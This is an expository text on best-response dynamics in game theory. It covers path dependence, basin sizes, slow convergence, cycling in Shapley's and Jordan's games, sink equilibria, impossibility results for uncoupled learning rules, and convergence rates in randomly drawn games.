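In the fire-sale model, runs from below need more care than runs from above. A small increase in what the other agents keep can let an agent meet the cap, so its best response may jump. Bertschinger and colleagues conjecture that a rising sequence can therefore approach a profile that is not an equilibrium.

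### Starting points and paths

Under a fixed playing order, each starting profile has one outcome, and the basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting profiles that lead to it. Under the random order, the same starting profile can lead to several equilibria, each with its own probability. The second fire-sale example shows how to calculate these probabilities.

If two agents keep their assets, one of them exceeds the cap and will sell when drawn, while the agent that has sold will go back to keeping. These two changes are equally likely to happen first. If only one agent keeps its assets, the next change is equally likely to lead to everyone selling or to two agents keeping. Let p be the probability that everyone ends up keeping when two agents keep at the start, and let q be the same probability when only one does. Then p = 1/2 + q/2 and q = p/2, so p = 2/3 and q = 1/3.

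| Agents keeping their assets at the start | Probability that all end up keeping | Probability that all end up selling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Differences between the rows show that the final equilibrium depends on the starting profile. The fractions in the middle rows show path dependence, because two runs from the same profile can reach different equilibria if different agents are randomly selected to update. A modeller who varies only the starting profile and reuses one seed can't separate the two effects.

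In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) similarly distinguishes sensitivity to initial conditions, in which the starting state determines what follows, from early path dependence, in which early random events change the probabilities of later ones. He also distinguishes processes in which the past affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long-run distribution of outcomes.

Early events can influence later ones within a run even when every run has the same long-run outcome, so evidence of that influence is not evidence of several long-run outcomes. Suppose an urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, and after each draw we return the ball and add a new one. If the new ball has the same colour as the one drawn, the long-run share of each colour differs from run to run. If it has the other colour, past draws still affect the next one, but the shares approach one half in every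 run.

The standard economic example comes from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, and the winner need not be the better one. A simple version has two kinds of adopters, who arrive in random order and choose once. One kind values technology X 2.5 units more than Y, the other values Y 2.5 units more than X, and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit to the value of the technology they chose. Once either technology leads by three adopters, everyone chooses it from then on. The two are equally likely to win at the start, but if the first arrival chooses X, its chance of winning rises to 2/3. A lead of two raises it to 5/6. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* describes this as non-ergodicity, because small events do not always average out.

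Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, and that constraints and harmful side effects can also cause it. The bridge game supports the claim that increasing returns aren't necessary, because its outcome depends on who moves first even though each driver makes the bridge worse for the other.

### How large the basins are

In *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games*, Collevecchio, Mimun and colleagues (2024) calculate basin sizes for a typical potential game with two agents. Each agent has K actions, and the potential is a random ranking of the K² profiles. The agents take turns, and each run stops after at most 2K steps. When K is large, the game has close to K/2 equilibria.

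The first mover's starting action does not affect the outcome, because its first best response depends only on the other agent's action. The K profiles that share an action of the second agent therefore all belong to the same basin. If each column of the payoff table holds one such set of profiles, every basin consists of whole columns. As K grows, the expected size of the basin of the equilibrium ranked εK from the top approaches e^√(1 − 2ε) columns, which is about 2.7 for the best equilibria and falls to 1 for the worst.

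Best responses thus favour better equilibria only slightly. A run from a random start ends in the better half of the equilibria with probability about 0.59. The average rank of the equilibrium reached is about 0.22K, compared with 0.25K if all equilibria were equally likely.

With K = 100, these limits suggest that there are about 50 equilibria and that the best one attracts about 2.7 per cent of starts. If its basin is that size, all 50 runs in a set with independent random starts will miss it about a quarter of the time. These figures apply to alternating play and random rankings, and a game with more structure could have a few large basins.

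### When stopping takes exponentially long

A potential function guarantees that the process stops, but stopping may take an impractical number of moves. In one example, three agents with two actions each all receive the same payoff: 1 at 000, 2 at 100, 3 at 110, 4 at 111, 5 at 011 and 0 everywhere else. If agents move one at a time, getting from 000 to 011 takes four moves whatever the updating order, because exactly one agent can improve at each step.

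The same construction works with more agents, using a snake in the box, which is a long path through the profiles that never passes next to an earlier part of itself. With n agents, the path can include about 0.3 × 2ⁿ profiles, or around 300,000 for 20 agents. With agents drawn at random, the one agent that can improve comes up once in 20 draws on average, so a full run needs about six million draws.

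A run would still be moving after a million draws, so an observer might wrongly conclude that it never settles. An observer could also mistake it for settled, because late in the run each move raises the payoff by less than 0.001 per cent and there is about a 36 per cent chance that 20 consecutive draws change nothing.

Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar showed in 2004 that congestion games can have the same problem. From some starting profiles, every sequence of improvements that reaches an equilibrium is exponentially long. They also proved that finding a pure equilibrium in a general congestion game is as hard as any problem in a large class of local-search problems. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving problems in that class.

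Convergence is much faster if each agent uses only one road. With n agents and m roads, there are at most nm different travel times, one for each road and number of users. If we replace these times with their ranks from shortest to longest, agents still prefer the same roads, but Rosenthal's sum now has n terms of at most nm each, so it cannot exceed n²m. Each improving move lowers the sum by at least 1, so there can be at most n²m moves, or 100,000 for 100 agents and 10 roads.

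The argument fails for routes that combine several roads, because replacing times with ranks can change which route has the smaller total. Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2008 that a similar bound holds if each agent's options form a matroid, a structure in which an agent can reach its best option by exchanging one resource at a time, gaining from each exchange. They also proved that this is the most general condition on the agents' options that guarantees convergence in a polynomial number of best responses.

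When a run of a fire-sale game starts with nobody selling, an agent can change the fraction it keeps by more than ε in at most n/ε rounds, because at least one of the n agents' fractions falls by more than ε in each such round. For ten agents and ε = 0.001, the limit is 10,000 rounds. Bertschinger and colleagues show that after a round with no change that large, play is approximately in equilibrium, in the sense that agents almost meet the cap and can gain little by changing their actions. But the profile may still be far from any exact equilibrium.

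## When best responses cycle

In games without a potential function, a sequence of best responses can return to its starting point, as in matching pennies. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game with two agents and three actions each in which even the long-run averages of a common learning rule do not converge.

### Shapley's game

In a common version, each agent chooses 1, 2 or 3. The first agent earns 1 if the numbers match. The second earns 1 if its number is one higher than the first agent's, with 1 counting as one higher than 3. All other payoffs are 0.

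| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose both agents start at 1. The second agent moves to 2, and the first follows. The second moves to 3, and the first follows. The second then returns to 1, and the first follows, which puts both back where they started. The loop has six profiles: 1/1, 1/2, 2/2, 2/3, 3/3 and 3/1. Only one agent has a reason to move at each profile, so the loop is the same whatever order they play in.

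From the other three profiles, a single move by either agent puts them in the loop. But if both agents move at once, they go from 1/3 to 3/2, then to 2/1 and back to 1/3, and neither ever earns anything.

The only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to choose all three numbers with equal probability, which earns each of them 1/3 on average. On the six-profile loop, exactly one agent earns 1 at any time, so if they spend equal time at each profile, each averages 1/2, which is more than at equilibrium.

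### Responding to the whole record

Shapley studied fictitious play, a learning rule that George Brown introduced around 1950. Under this rule, an agent best-responds to how often the others have played each action over the whole past, whereas the best-response dynamic uses only their current actions. Because a long record changes slowly, one might expect fictitious play to damp the cycling.

In matching pennies, the frequency of each action converges to equilibrium, although the agents keep switching actions. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, both agents had shown heads 50.25 per cent of the time after 20,000 steps, close to the equilibrium half. The runs between switches kept getting longer, but so slowly that each new run was a smaller share of the record, which is why the frequencies converge. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge in every two-agent zero-sum game.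 A simulation of such a game should therefore report average behaviour, since the last action played is no closer to equilibrium than the first.

In Shapley's game, the averages also fail to settle. The agents cycle through the same six profiles, but an agent switches only when recent play outweighs the older record. Because that record keeps growing, each stay at a profile ends up longer than the last by a factor μ of about 1.47, the solution of μ³ = μ² + 1. A full lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before, so the latest lap always makes up most of the record. The share of time an agent has spent on any one action keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 per cent instead of settling at a third.

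Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, recount a 2005 proof by Ulrich Berger that fictitious play converges in two-agent games whenever one agent has only two actions. A two-agent example of cycling therefore needs at least three actions for each agent. With three agents, fictitious play can fail to converge even when each has only two actions. In a game that James Jordan published in 1993, the first agent wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Fictitious play follows a loop through six of the eight action profiles, leaving out only the two in which all three agents choose the same action.

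### Loops that cannot be left

Predicting the outcome of a process that may never stop requires a concept that covers loops as well as equilibria. In 2005, Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta proposed the sink equilibrium, a set of profiles in the best-response graph that no arrow leaves and in which every profile can be reached from every other. A pure Nash equilibrium at which no agent is indifferent is a sink equilibrium with one member, and the loop in Shapley's game is a sink equilibrium that has six.

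Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium. Under the random order, a run enters a sink equilibrium with probability one and then keeps returning to every strategy profile in it. The clockwork order can instead trap a run in a loop that is not a sink, as in the three-agent game from the first section.

A single game can have both kinds of sink. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) give an example by adding a third action, c, to matching pennies.

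| | Second plays a | Second plays b | Second plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays a | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| First plays b | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| First plays c | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is c/c. If agents keep an action that is already a best response, a run that starts anywhere else ends up in the matching-pennies loop between a and b.

A sink can also contain more than one loop. Suppose four agents form two separate pairs, each playing matching pennies. At every profile, one agent in each pair would gain by switching, and under the random order either of them may move first. The sink contains all 16 profiles, and a run visits them in no fixed sequence.

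Goemans and his co-authors used sinks to measure how well a system performs when it never settles, by comparing average welfare inside a sink with the best achievable welfare. The result can differ greatly from a measure based on equilibria. As Biggar and Papadimitriou note, Robert Kleinberg and others showed in 2011 that in some versions of Jordan's game the payoffs around the loop can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

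### Which cycles are stable

A cycle matters in practice only if runs from slightly different starting points also end up following it. Biggar and Papadimitriou show how to check this for two processes. The first is a continuous-time version of fictitious play, which they call best-response dynamics, though it differs from the one-at-a-time process defined earlier. The second is the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the agent's current average. They call a cycle stable if all runs that start in some region follow it forever and approach the same long-run pattern.

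Their test keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far. While play stays at one profile, every total grows at a constant rate, and an agent switches when another action's total catches up with its current action's total. The totals at the end of a stay are therefore a linear function of the totals at its start, so a matrix describes each stay and the product of these matrices describes one full cycle.

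The cycle is stable if two conditions hold. First, this product has a real eigenvalue λ that is above 1 and larger in magnitude than all the others. Second, play that starts from the corresponding eigenvector follows the cycle and spends a positive time at every profile. In Shapley's game λ is about 9.9, so each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before. In matching pennies λ is 1, so laps in continuous time repeat without growing. Infinitely many orbits circle the equilibrium, and a small disturbance moves play permanently from one to another. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a cycle persistent but not stable.

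The test takes polynomial time in the size of the game and the length of the cycle, and it gives the same result for both processes. For some cycles, the best-response arrows are almost enough to establish stability. If a cycle has more than four profiles and any other move from it would lower the moving agent's payoff, the cycle is stable whatever the exact payoffs. Shapley's loop meets this condition if payoffs in the three profiles outside it are slightly below 0. With the payoffs above, an agent earning 0 can switch to its third action without lowering its payoff, so the general theorem does not apply, but the eigenvalue test does. Cycles of four profiles are a special case because only two agents can take part in them, and the game they play is equivalent to one of pure conflict.

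Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but nobody knows whether an efficient method exists for finding a stable cycle or showing that a game has none. The results also do not cover games whose play never becomes periodic.

### What no rule can guarantee

When a best-response simulation cycles, three theorems limit a modeller's search for a better rule. They rest on different premises and come from Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), their 2006 paper, and *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues.

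| | Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003 | Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006 | Milionis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| May agents use the others' payoffs? | No | No | Yes |
| May they use chance? | No | Yes | No |
| What may they respond to? | Current mixed strategies | Actions in the last round | Current mixed strategies |
| What can no such rule guarantee? | Convergence to the only Nash equilibrium | Settling on a pure equilibrium wherever one exists | Convergence to exactly the set of Nash equilibria, in a strong sense |

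The 2003 theorem concerns smooth rules in continuous time. The rules must also be uncoupled, meaning that an agent's adjustment depends on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies but not on the others' payoffs. Agents need not try to improve their payoffs.

One proof uses Jordan's game, whose only equilibrium is for all three agents to play each of their two actions with probability one half. Suppose agent 1 drifts slightly away from one half while the others stay there. This new profile is the equilibrium of a nearby game that differs only in agent 3's payoffs, so agent 1 must not move in that game. Its own payoffs are the same in both games, so it also doesn't move in the original game, where it should return to one half. The same holds for the other two agents, so none of them corrects its own errors. The matrix that describes how small errors evolve therefore has zeros along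 its diagonal, and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Errors can die out at the rate the theorem requires only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when they sum to zero.

The theorem rules out a convergence guarantee that covers every game, but it allows convergence in particular classes, such as potential games or dominance-solvable games. It also allows uncoupled rules that stay near equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly leave it, and rules that converge to correlated equilibria, in which agents condition their actions on shared signals.

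Agents that can choose at random could try profiles until one is an equilibrium, but no agent can recognise an equilibrium alone, since it can check only its own payoff. The 2006 paper shows that remembering the last round is not enough. An agent already playing a best response has to stay put, because with different payoffs for the other agent the current profile could be the only pure equilibrium. In the game with the third action c, at most one agent can therefore move from any profile. If neither plays c, one move cannot reach c/c. If only one plays c, the other is already playing a best response and cannot move. So play never reaches c/c from any other profile.

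Remembering two rounds is enough. Hart and Mas-Colell give a rule that settles on a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. An agent repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and the action is a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The repetition is a signal that all the agents can see, and it tells each of them to check its own payoff. If every check succeeds, the profile stays in place for good. (For two agents whose best responses are always unique, one round of memory is enough after all.)

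This exhaustive search is slow because the agents have to reach an equilibrium by chance and then repeat it in the next round. With ten agents, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, there are 1,024 profiles and the search takes about a million rounds on average. For mixed equilibria, the same paper shows that a longer but finite memory of past actions makes average play converge to an approximate equilibrium, but cannot guarantee that behaviour in each period converges to one.

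Milionis and colleagues drop the restriction on information, so their rules may use every agent's payoffs, but the rules must still be continuous, deterministic and without memory. In their main example, two agents have three actions each, and the game's equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all mixed strategies has no hole, so no continuous motion can draw all of it into that ring.

Whether a rule converges depends on how convergence is defined. Milionis and colleagues call a profile recurrent if the process can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges, and they require the recurrent profiles to be exactly the equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that it is easy to meet the weaker requirement of reaching an equilibrium from every start. A rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium does this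 in every game, but it fails the stricter test in the ring game. If the rule also stops at every other equilibrium, nudges can carry the process along the ring and away from the target, and the rule then takes it back through profiles that are not equilibria, which makes those profiles recurrent.

Rings of equilibria are rare, and almost any small change in the payoffs breaks them. Milionis and colleagues prove that games without such coincidences have rules that pass the strict test. But for approximate equilibria, the impossibility extends to a range of games around their example.

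The known rules that pass are impractical because an agent must find an equilibrium before it can compute even one step, and no efficient way to find one is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is unavoidable, and that any rule that converges in every game and has quickly computable steps would yield a fast method for finding equilibria. They prove this for one family of rules, but the general conjecture is open. It is hard to settle partly because a rule with easy steps might still need exponentially many of them.

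### Delayed information

Cycles can also arise when agents learn of each other's moves late. In the keyboard game, one-at-a-time best responses stop after a single move. Suppose instead that each agent announces its layout changes in messages that take time to arrive. The first agent has DVORAK and the second has QWERTY. The first switches to QWERTY, but before its message arrives, the second switches to DVORAK. When the messages arrive, each agent switches again before it hears of the other's latest change, which returns both to their original layouts. The agents never move at the same moment, but the cycle can continue forever if the same pattern of delays repeats.

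In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, presented in 2013, Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues analyse this process in general. They let messages take any length of time, provided that all arrive eventually and in the order sent. They call a game convergent if play reaches a pure equilibrium from every start under every such pattern of delays. Their motivating case is the protocol that internet networks use to choose routes for each other's traffic, where oscillations can cause outages.

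Aaron Jaggard, Michael Schapira and Rebecca Wright showed in 2011 that if best responses are unique and a game has two or more pure equilibria, some pattern of delays keeps it oscillating. This applies to the bridge game from the previous section, even though its potential function guarantees that orderly updating stops. A single equilibrium does not guarantee convergence either. Building on the 2011 result, Engelberg and colleagues prove that when best responses are unique and there are only two agents, or only two actions for each agent, a game converges under all delays exactly when it is dominance-solvable. These are worst-case results, and delays drawn at random may break up an oscillation that a carefully chosen pattern would sustain.

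When agents take turns and see each other's actions immediately, a program can check for convergence by examining every profile and searching for loops, which is practical for a small fixed number of agents. Engelberg and colleagues prove that when delays are unlimited, no algorithm can decide whether play converges for all games with 11 agents, though they give an efficient algorithm for two agents. The queues of undelivered messages can grow without limit, so they can serve as a computer's memory, and deciding whether play always stops becomes as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input. A simulation that caps the length of its queues has finitely many states, so the impossibility result no longer applies, though the number of states may still be enormous.

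### Recognising a cycle in a run

If the moves are deterministic, a repeat of the complete state proves that a run is cycling, provided that the strategy profile changed in between. The same state always has the same successor, so everything since its first appearance will happen again. The complete state includes the turn, the agents' memory and, if information is delayed, any undelivered messages. A repeated profile alone doesn't prove a cycle, because the rest of the state may differ.

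A program can detect a cycle by storing every state it visits and checking each new state for a match. If that takes too much memory, it can run two copies of the simulation, one twice as fast as the other. Once both are in the cycle, the faster copy gains one step on the slower copy at each update until the two are in the same state.

Two kinds of process need a different test. When actions are continuous, a run can come close to an earlier state while still converging, as four identical agents do in a Tullock contest with simultaneous updating. The program should check whether the distances between successive near-repetitions shrink. In fictitious play, the record of past actions grows at every step, so the full state never recurs even when the actions cycle in a fixed order. The program should instead look at how long play stays on each action, and the eigenvalue test can confirm that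 the pattern will last.

Under the random order, a run that repeats a profile may still leave the loop, as it eventually does in the three-agent game. To tell whether it can leave, a program has to compute the set of profiles that the run can still reach. The program starts from the current profile and follows the arrow for every possible best response by every agent, including ties. It then does the same from each new profile until it finds no more.

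- If the set contains no pure equilibrium, the run will never stop.
- If a pure equilibrium can be reached from every profile in the set, the run will stop with probability one, provided that agents keep an action that is already a best response.
- If a pure equilibrium can be reached from only some of them, the run may stop or may enter a loop that it cannot leave, depending on the draws.

In Shapley's game, the search from 1/1 finds six profiles and no equilibrium. For the two pairs playing matching pennies, it finds 16 profiles. Looking for a repeating sequence in the output would miss the second case because the order of the profiles keeps changing.

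The computation required depends on how many profiles the run can reach. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million profiles, which an ordinary computer can search completely. Fifty such agents have about 10¹⁵, so the search is practical only if the run has already entered a small part of the graph. A search that ends early cannot rule out that the run will stop, because an unexplored move could lead to an equilibrium.

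## How often best-response dynamics converge in randomly drawn games

Searching the best-response graph shows how one game behaves. To see how behaviour varies across games, researchers generate many games at random and count how often play reaches a pure equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues follow the standard method, in which each agent's payoff at each profile is an independent draw from a continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of an agent's actions is equally likely to be its best response to any combination of the others' actions. Every best-response graph is therefore equally likely, whichever continuous distribution the payoffs come from.

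The smallest case, with two agents and two actions each, can be counted by hand. Each agent can respond to the other in four ways: always play the first action, always play the second, copy the other agent, or do the opposite. That makes 16 equally likely games. In two of them, one agent copies and the other does the opposite, which is matching pennies and has no pure equilibrium. Another two, where both agents copy or both do the opposite, have two pure equilibria, as in the keyboard game. The remaining 12 have one each. So 87.5 per cent of these games have a pure equilibrium, and the average number of pure equilibria per game is exactly 1.

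The average number of pure equilibria stays at 1 in larger games. If n agents have m actions each, there are mⁿ profiles, and each is an equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ, because every agent's action has to be the best of m. As the number of agents or actions grows, the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, in which the probability of exactly k equilibria is 1/(e·k!). Imelda Powers showed this in 1990 for growing numbers of actions. A large random game therefore has no pure equilibrium with probability 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so a rule that can rest only at a pure equilibrium can settle in at most about 63 per cent of large random games.

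### Two agents

With two agents and many actions, best-response dynamics converge far less often than that ceiling allows. Suppose the agents take turns and have m actions each. After the first move, there is a 1/m probability that the next agent's best response is the action it is already playing, in which case the run stops at an equilibrium. If the best response is an action the agent played earlier and then dropped, the run has entered a cycle. Otherwise the agent moves to a new action and play continues.

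The chance of reaching an equilibrium stays at 1/m for every move, but the chance of returning to a dropped action, and so entering a cycle, rises as more actions are dropped. The first repetition takes on the order of √m moves, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. The total chance of reaching an equilibrium is therefore on the order of √m × 1/m = 1/√m. Heinrich and colleagues show that it is approximately √(π/m) for large m.

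For m = 100, this is √(π/100) ≈ 17.7 per cent, and their exact formula gives 16.9 per cent. A run therefore finds an equilibrium in little more than a quarter of the games that have one. It ends in a loop of four profiles with probability 15 per cent and in a loop of six with probability 13 per cent. Half of all runs reach an equilibrium or close a loop within about 17 moves, although the game has 10,000 profiles.

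With two agents, the clockwork and random orders give the same probability of convergence. If the random order draws the same agent twice in a row, that agent is already playing a best response and keeps it. The run passes through the same profiles as it would if the agents alternated, but lasts about twice as long, because it takes two draws on average to pick the other agent.

Agents who accept any improvement do much better. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, compare best responses with better responses, in which an agent picks at random among all the actions that would raise its payoff. As the number of actions grows, better responses reach an equilibrium in almost every two-agent game that has one, while the share of games in which best responses do so goes to zero. (With two actions the rules are identical, since the only possible improvement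 is the best response.)

The reason is that better responses are much harder to trap. The four profiles where two rows of the payoff table cross two columns trap best responses if the agents' best responses form a loop through them. Large random games contain, on average, one such loop for every two games. To trap better responses, the four profiles must also contain the moving agent's two highest payoffs in each of those rows and columns, because any other improvement would let the agent leave the loop. With 100 actions each, fewer than one game in 20 million has a trap of this kind.

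### Three or more agents

With more than two agents, convergence depends heavily on the playing order. In the three-agent example from Heinrich and colleagues in the first section, the random order eventually reaches the equilibrium, but the clockwork order can cycle for ever because the only agent that could break the loop never gets its turn at a profile where it would do so.

Most large games behave like this example. Call the combination of the others' actions an agent's environment, and let q be the number of environments facing the agent that has the fewest. If n agents have m actions each, q is mⁿ⁻¹. In the clockwork order, an agent that meets the same environment on a second turn responds as it did before, and everything after that repeats. By the birthday argument, this happens after roughly √q rotations, while the chance that any one move reaches an equilibrium is only about 1/q.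 Heinrich and colleagues prove that the probability of convergence lies between

1/(4√(nq)) and 6n√(ln q)/√q.

Both bounds go to zero as the number of agents grows, or as the number of actions available to at least two agents grows. With 30 agents and two actions each, the upper bound is about 3.5 per cent. With ten such agents it is above 100 per cent and so useless, which means smaller games need simulation.

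For each combination of agents and actions, Heinrich and colleagues drew ten batches of 1,000 games and ran the process on every game. Runs in clockwork order converged less often as the number of agents or actions grew, and games with the same q converged about equally often, even when the games were small. Three agents with ten actions each and two agents with 100 actions each both give q = 100, so a clockwork run should stop in about 17 per cent of such games. Under the random order, the frequency quickly settled near 63 per cent whenever there were more than two agents, which means that these runs stopped in nearly every game that had an equilibrium.

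This happens even though almost every large game contains loops. If we fix the actions of all but two agents in a game with two actions each, the remaining two play matching pennies with probability 1/8, as in the count of 16 games above. A ten-agent game contains 11,520 of these two-agent games, so we should expect about 1,440 loops. But a run in random order can stay in a loop only if none of the other eight agents would gain by moving at any of the loop's four profiles, which has probability 1/2³², or about one in four billion.

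Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, proved that when many agents have two actions each, best-response dynamics in random order almost always reach a pure equilibrium. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, extended this to more actions and proved a stronger result. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best-response paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. When there are many more agents than actions per agent, all but an exponentially small share of the games with a pure equilibrium are connected.

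The companion paper *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) covers games with few agents and many actions. It shows that the connected share approaches zero for two agents, about 98.7 per cent for three and 99.998 per cent for four. These theorems describe typical games, so they are compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's result that no rule with such a short memory can succeed in every game.

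In a connected game, runs in random order are guaranteed to stop, but where they stop can depend on chance. If the game has two equilibria, a run that starts anywhere else can end at either. Combined with the Poisson distribution, this gives the following breakdown for large random games with many agents.

| Pure equilibria | Share of games | Runs in random order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Never stop |
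| One | 37% | Almost always stop, at the same equilibrium from every start |
| Two or more | 26% | Almost always stop, at an equilibrium that depends on the draws |

Among the games in which runs stop, about 58 per cent thus have a single outcome. Ties between payoffs make a single outcome much rarer. Amiet and colleagues consider many agents with two actions each, and let α be the probability that two payoffs are equal. The expected number of equilibria among N agents is (1 + α)ᴺ. With 20 agents, a 10 per cent chance of ties raises this number from 1 to 6.7. If every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, α is 1/2, and a game with 15 agents has about 438 equilibria on average. A simulation that rounds payoffs or scores agents in whole numbers may therefore have many equilibria that a version with finer payoffs would lack.

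If agents move only when they strictly gain, best-response dynamics still almost always reach an equilibrium when α is below about 0.68. But once α is 1/2 or more, some equilibria may be unreachable from a given starting profile, so repeated runs from that profile would never find them.

### Success and speed

Heinrich and colleagues also tried playing orders between the two extremes. They drew a sequence of turns in which every agent appeared at least once and repeated it indefinitely. The shortest sequence is the clockwork order, and very long ones resemble the random order. In games with three agents and two or three actions each, more runs reached an equilibrium when the sequence was longer, but the successful runs took more steps on average.

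The random order takes longer partly because some draws pick an agent with no reason to move, and partly because it succeeds from starts where the clockwork order fails. In the three-agent game from the first section, the clockwork order reaches the equilibrium from only two of the eight starts, in at most one move. The random order also reaches it from starts inside the loop, taking 15 draws on average when it starts at state 100. Comparing only the lengths of successful runs would therefore favour the clockwork order, even though it fails more often.

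The theorems on connectedness give no upper bound on how long a run can take. Johnston and colleagues leave convergence time aside because it depends on the rule and the game.

### How the agents' payoffs are related

So far, each agent's payoffs have been independent of the other agents' payoffs, but in most models they are related. Karelas and colleagues compared several kinds of random two-agent games in which each agent has m actions. In a symmetric game, the agents face the same payoffs with their roles exchanged. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and in a common-interest game both always receive the same payoff. The loop counts below include each pure equilibrium as the shortest kind of loop, and all but the equilibrium counts are approximations for large m.

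| Payoffs | Expected pure equilibria | Expected loops, including equilibria | Longest loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | ½ ln m | Of the order of √m |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/m | ¾ ln m | Of the order of √m |
| Zero-sum | (m!)²/(2m − 1)! | ½ ln m | Of the order of √m |
| Common-interest | m²/(2m − 1) | m²/(2m − 1) | Equilibria only |

In a common-interest game, a profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest of the 2m − 1 payoffs in its row and column. With 100 actions each, the expected number of equilibria is 10,000/199, or about 50, as in the random potential games discussed earlier. By contrast, only about one zero-sum game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium when each agent has ten actions, so practically every run cycles. Symmetric games have an extra equilibrium on average because a profile in which both agents play the same action needs to meet only one best-response condition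 instead of two.

When two agents take turns, each starting profile leads to exactly one loop or equilibrium, so the number of loops, counting each equilibrium as one, is the number of possible long-run outcomes. For independent payoffs, ½ ln m is only 2.3 at 100 actions and 6.9 at a million. A few dozen random starts would usually find most of the outcomes of such a game. In a common-interest game with 100 actions, they would miss many of the about 50 equilibria.

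Even a little common interest improves the prospects of convergence. In *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) give the two agents the same payoff at each profile with probability p and independent payoffs otherwise. If both have m actions, the expected number of equilibria is p·m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p). For m = 100 and p = 0.1, this is 5.9. Since each agent has 100 best responses, one for each action of the other, the probability that a given best response is an equilibrium rises from 1 per cent at p = 0 to 5.9 per cent.

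As m grows, that probability approaches p/2 instead of falling to zero. Loops also take longer to close, so the run usually reaches an equilibrium first. Mimun and colleagues prove that the probability of convergence tends to one for every fixed p above zero, but to zero at p = 0. With few actions, however, a loop may still close before a small p has much effect.

Common interest does not always lead agents to an equilibrium when they update simultaneously. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that in random potential games with two agents and enough actions, play almost always ends up alternating between two profiles. It does so within 16 rounds with probability 99 per cent. In their simulations of simultaneous updating with three or more agents, by contrast, the probability of reaching an equilibrium approached one as the number of actions grew. They found the same pattern in games that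 had strongly correlated payoffs but no exact potential.

### Loops as a forecast for other learning rules

In 2019, Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer tested whether best-response loops also predict the behaviour of more elaborate learning rules. They simulated random two-agent games with payoffs ranging from zero-sum to common-interest. The rules included fictitious play, the replicator dynamic, reinforcement learning, in which agents repeat actions that have earned high payoffs, and level-k reasoning, in which an agent thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what the other will do. According to a summary by Karelas and colleagues, the loops in a game's best-response graph predicted whether these rules converged.

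This is useful because a program can find every loop in a two-agent game by following one arrow from each action, without running any learning rule. However, the forecast is statistical and can fail in a particular game. Every action in matching pennies lies on a single loop, yet the frequencies of heads and tails converge to equilibrium under fictitious play.

### From an average to one simulation

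Real models have structure that randomly drawn games lack. Nearby prices usually earn similar profits, agents of one type often share a payoff function, and many agents interact only with their neighbours. Mimun and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which probability distribution over games would be natural. The 63 per cent figure is therefore not the probability that a particular simulation has a pure equilibrium. Congestion games, for example, always have one, but they hardly affect the average because they are potential games, which make up a vanishing share of large random games.

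Some conclusions carry over to narrower classes of games. Johnston and colleagues show that almost all games in a class are connected if the class keeps at least a fixed positive share of all games with an equilibrium as the number of agents grows. This result covers games with exactly three pure equilibria. It does not cover potential games or any other class whose share shrinks to zero, so each of these needs its own analysis.

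The averages are more useful for interpreting a run that fails to stop. Suppose a clockwork run cycles in a random game with three agents and ten actions each. About 63 per cent of such games have an equilibrium and about 17 per cent of clockwork runs reach one, so the chance that this game has an equilibrium falls only to (0.63 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), or about 55 per cent. In any game, random or not, if a run in random order enters a set of profiles that it cannot leave, no other one-at-a-time order can leave it either. A modeller whose clockwork simulation cycles should therefore rerun it in random order before concluding that play cannot settle.

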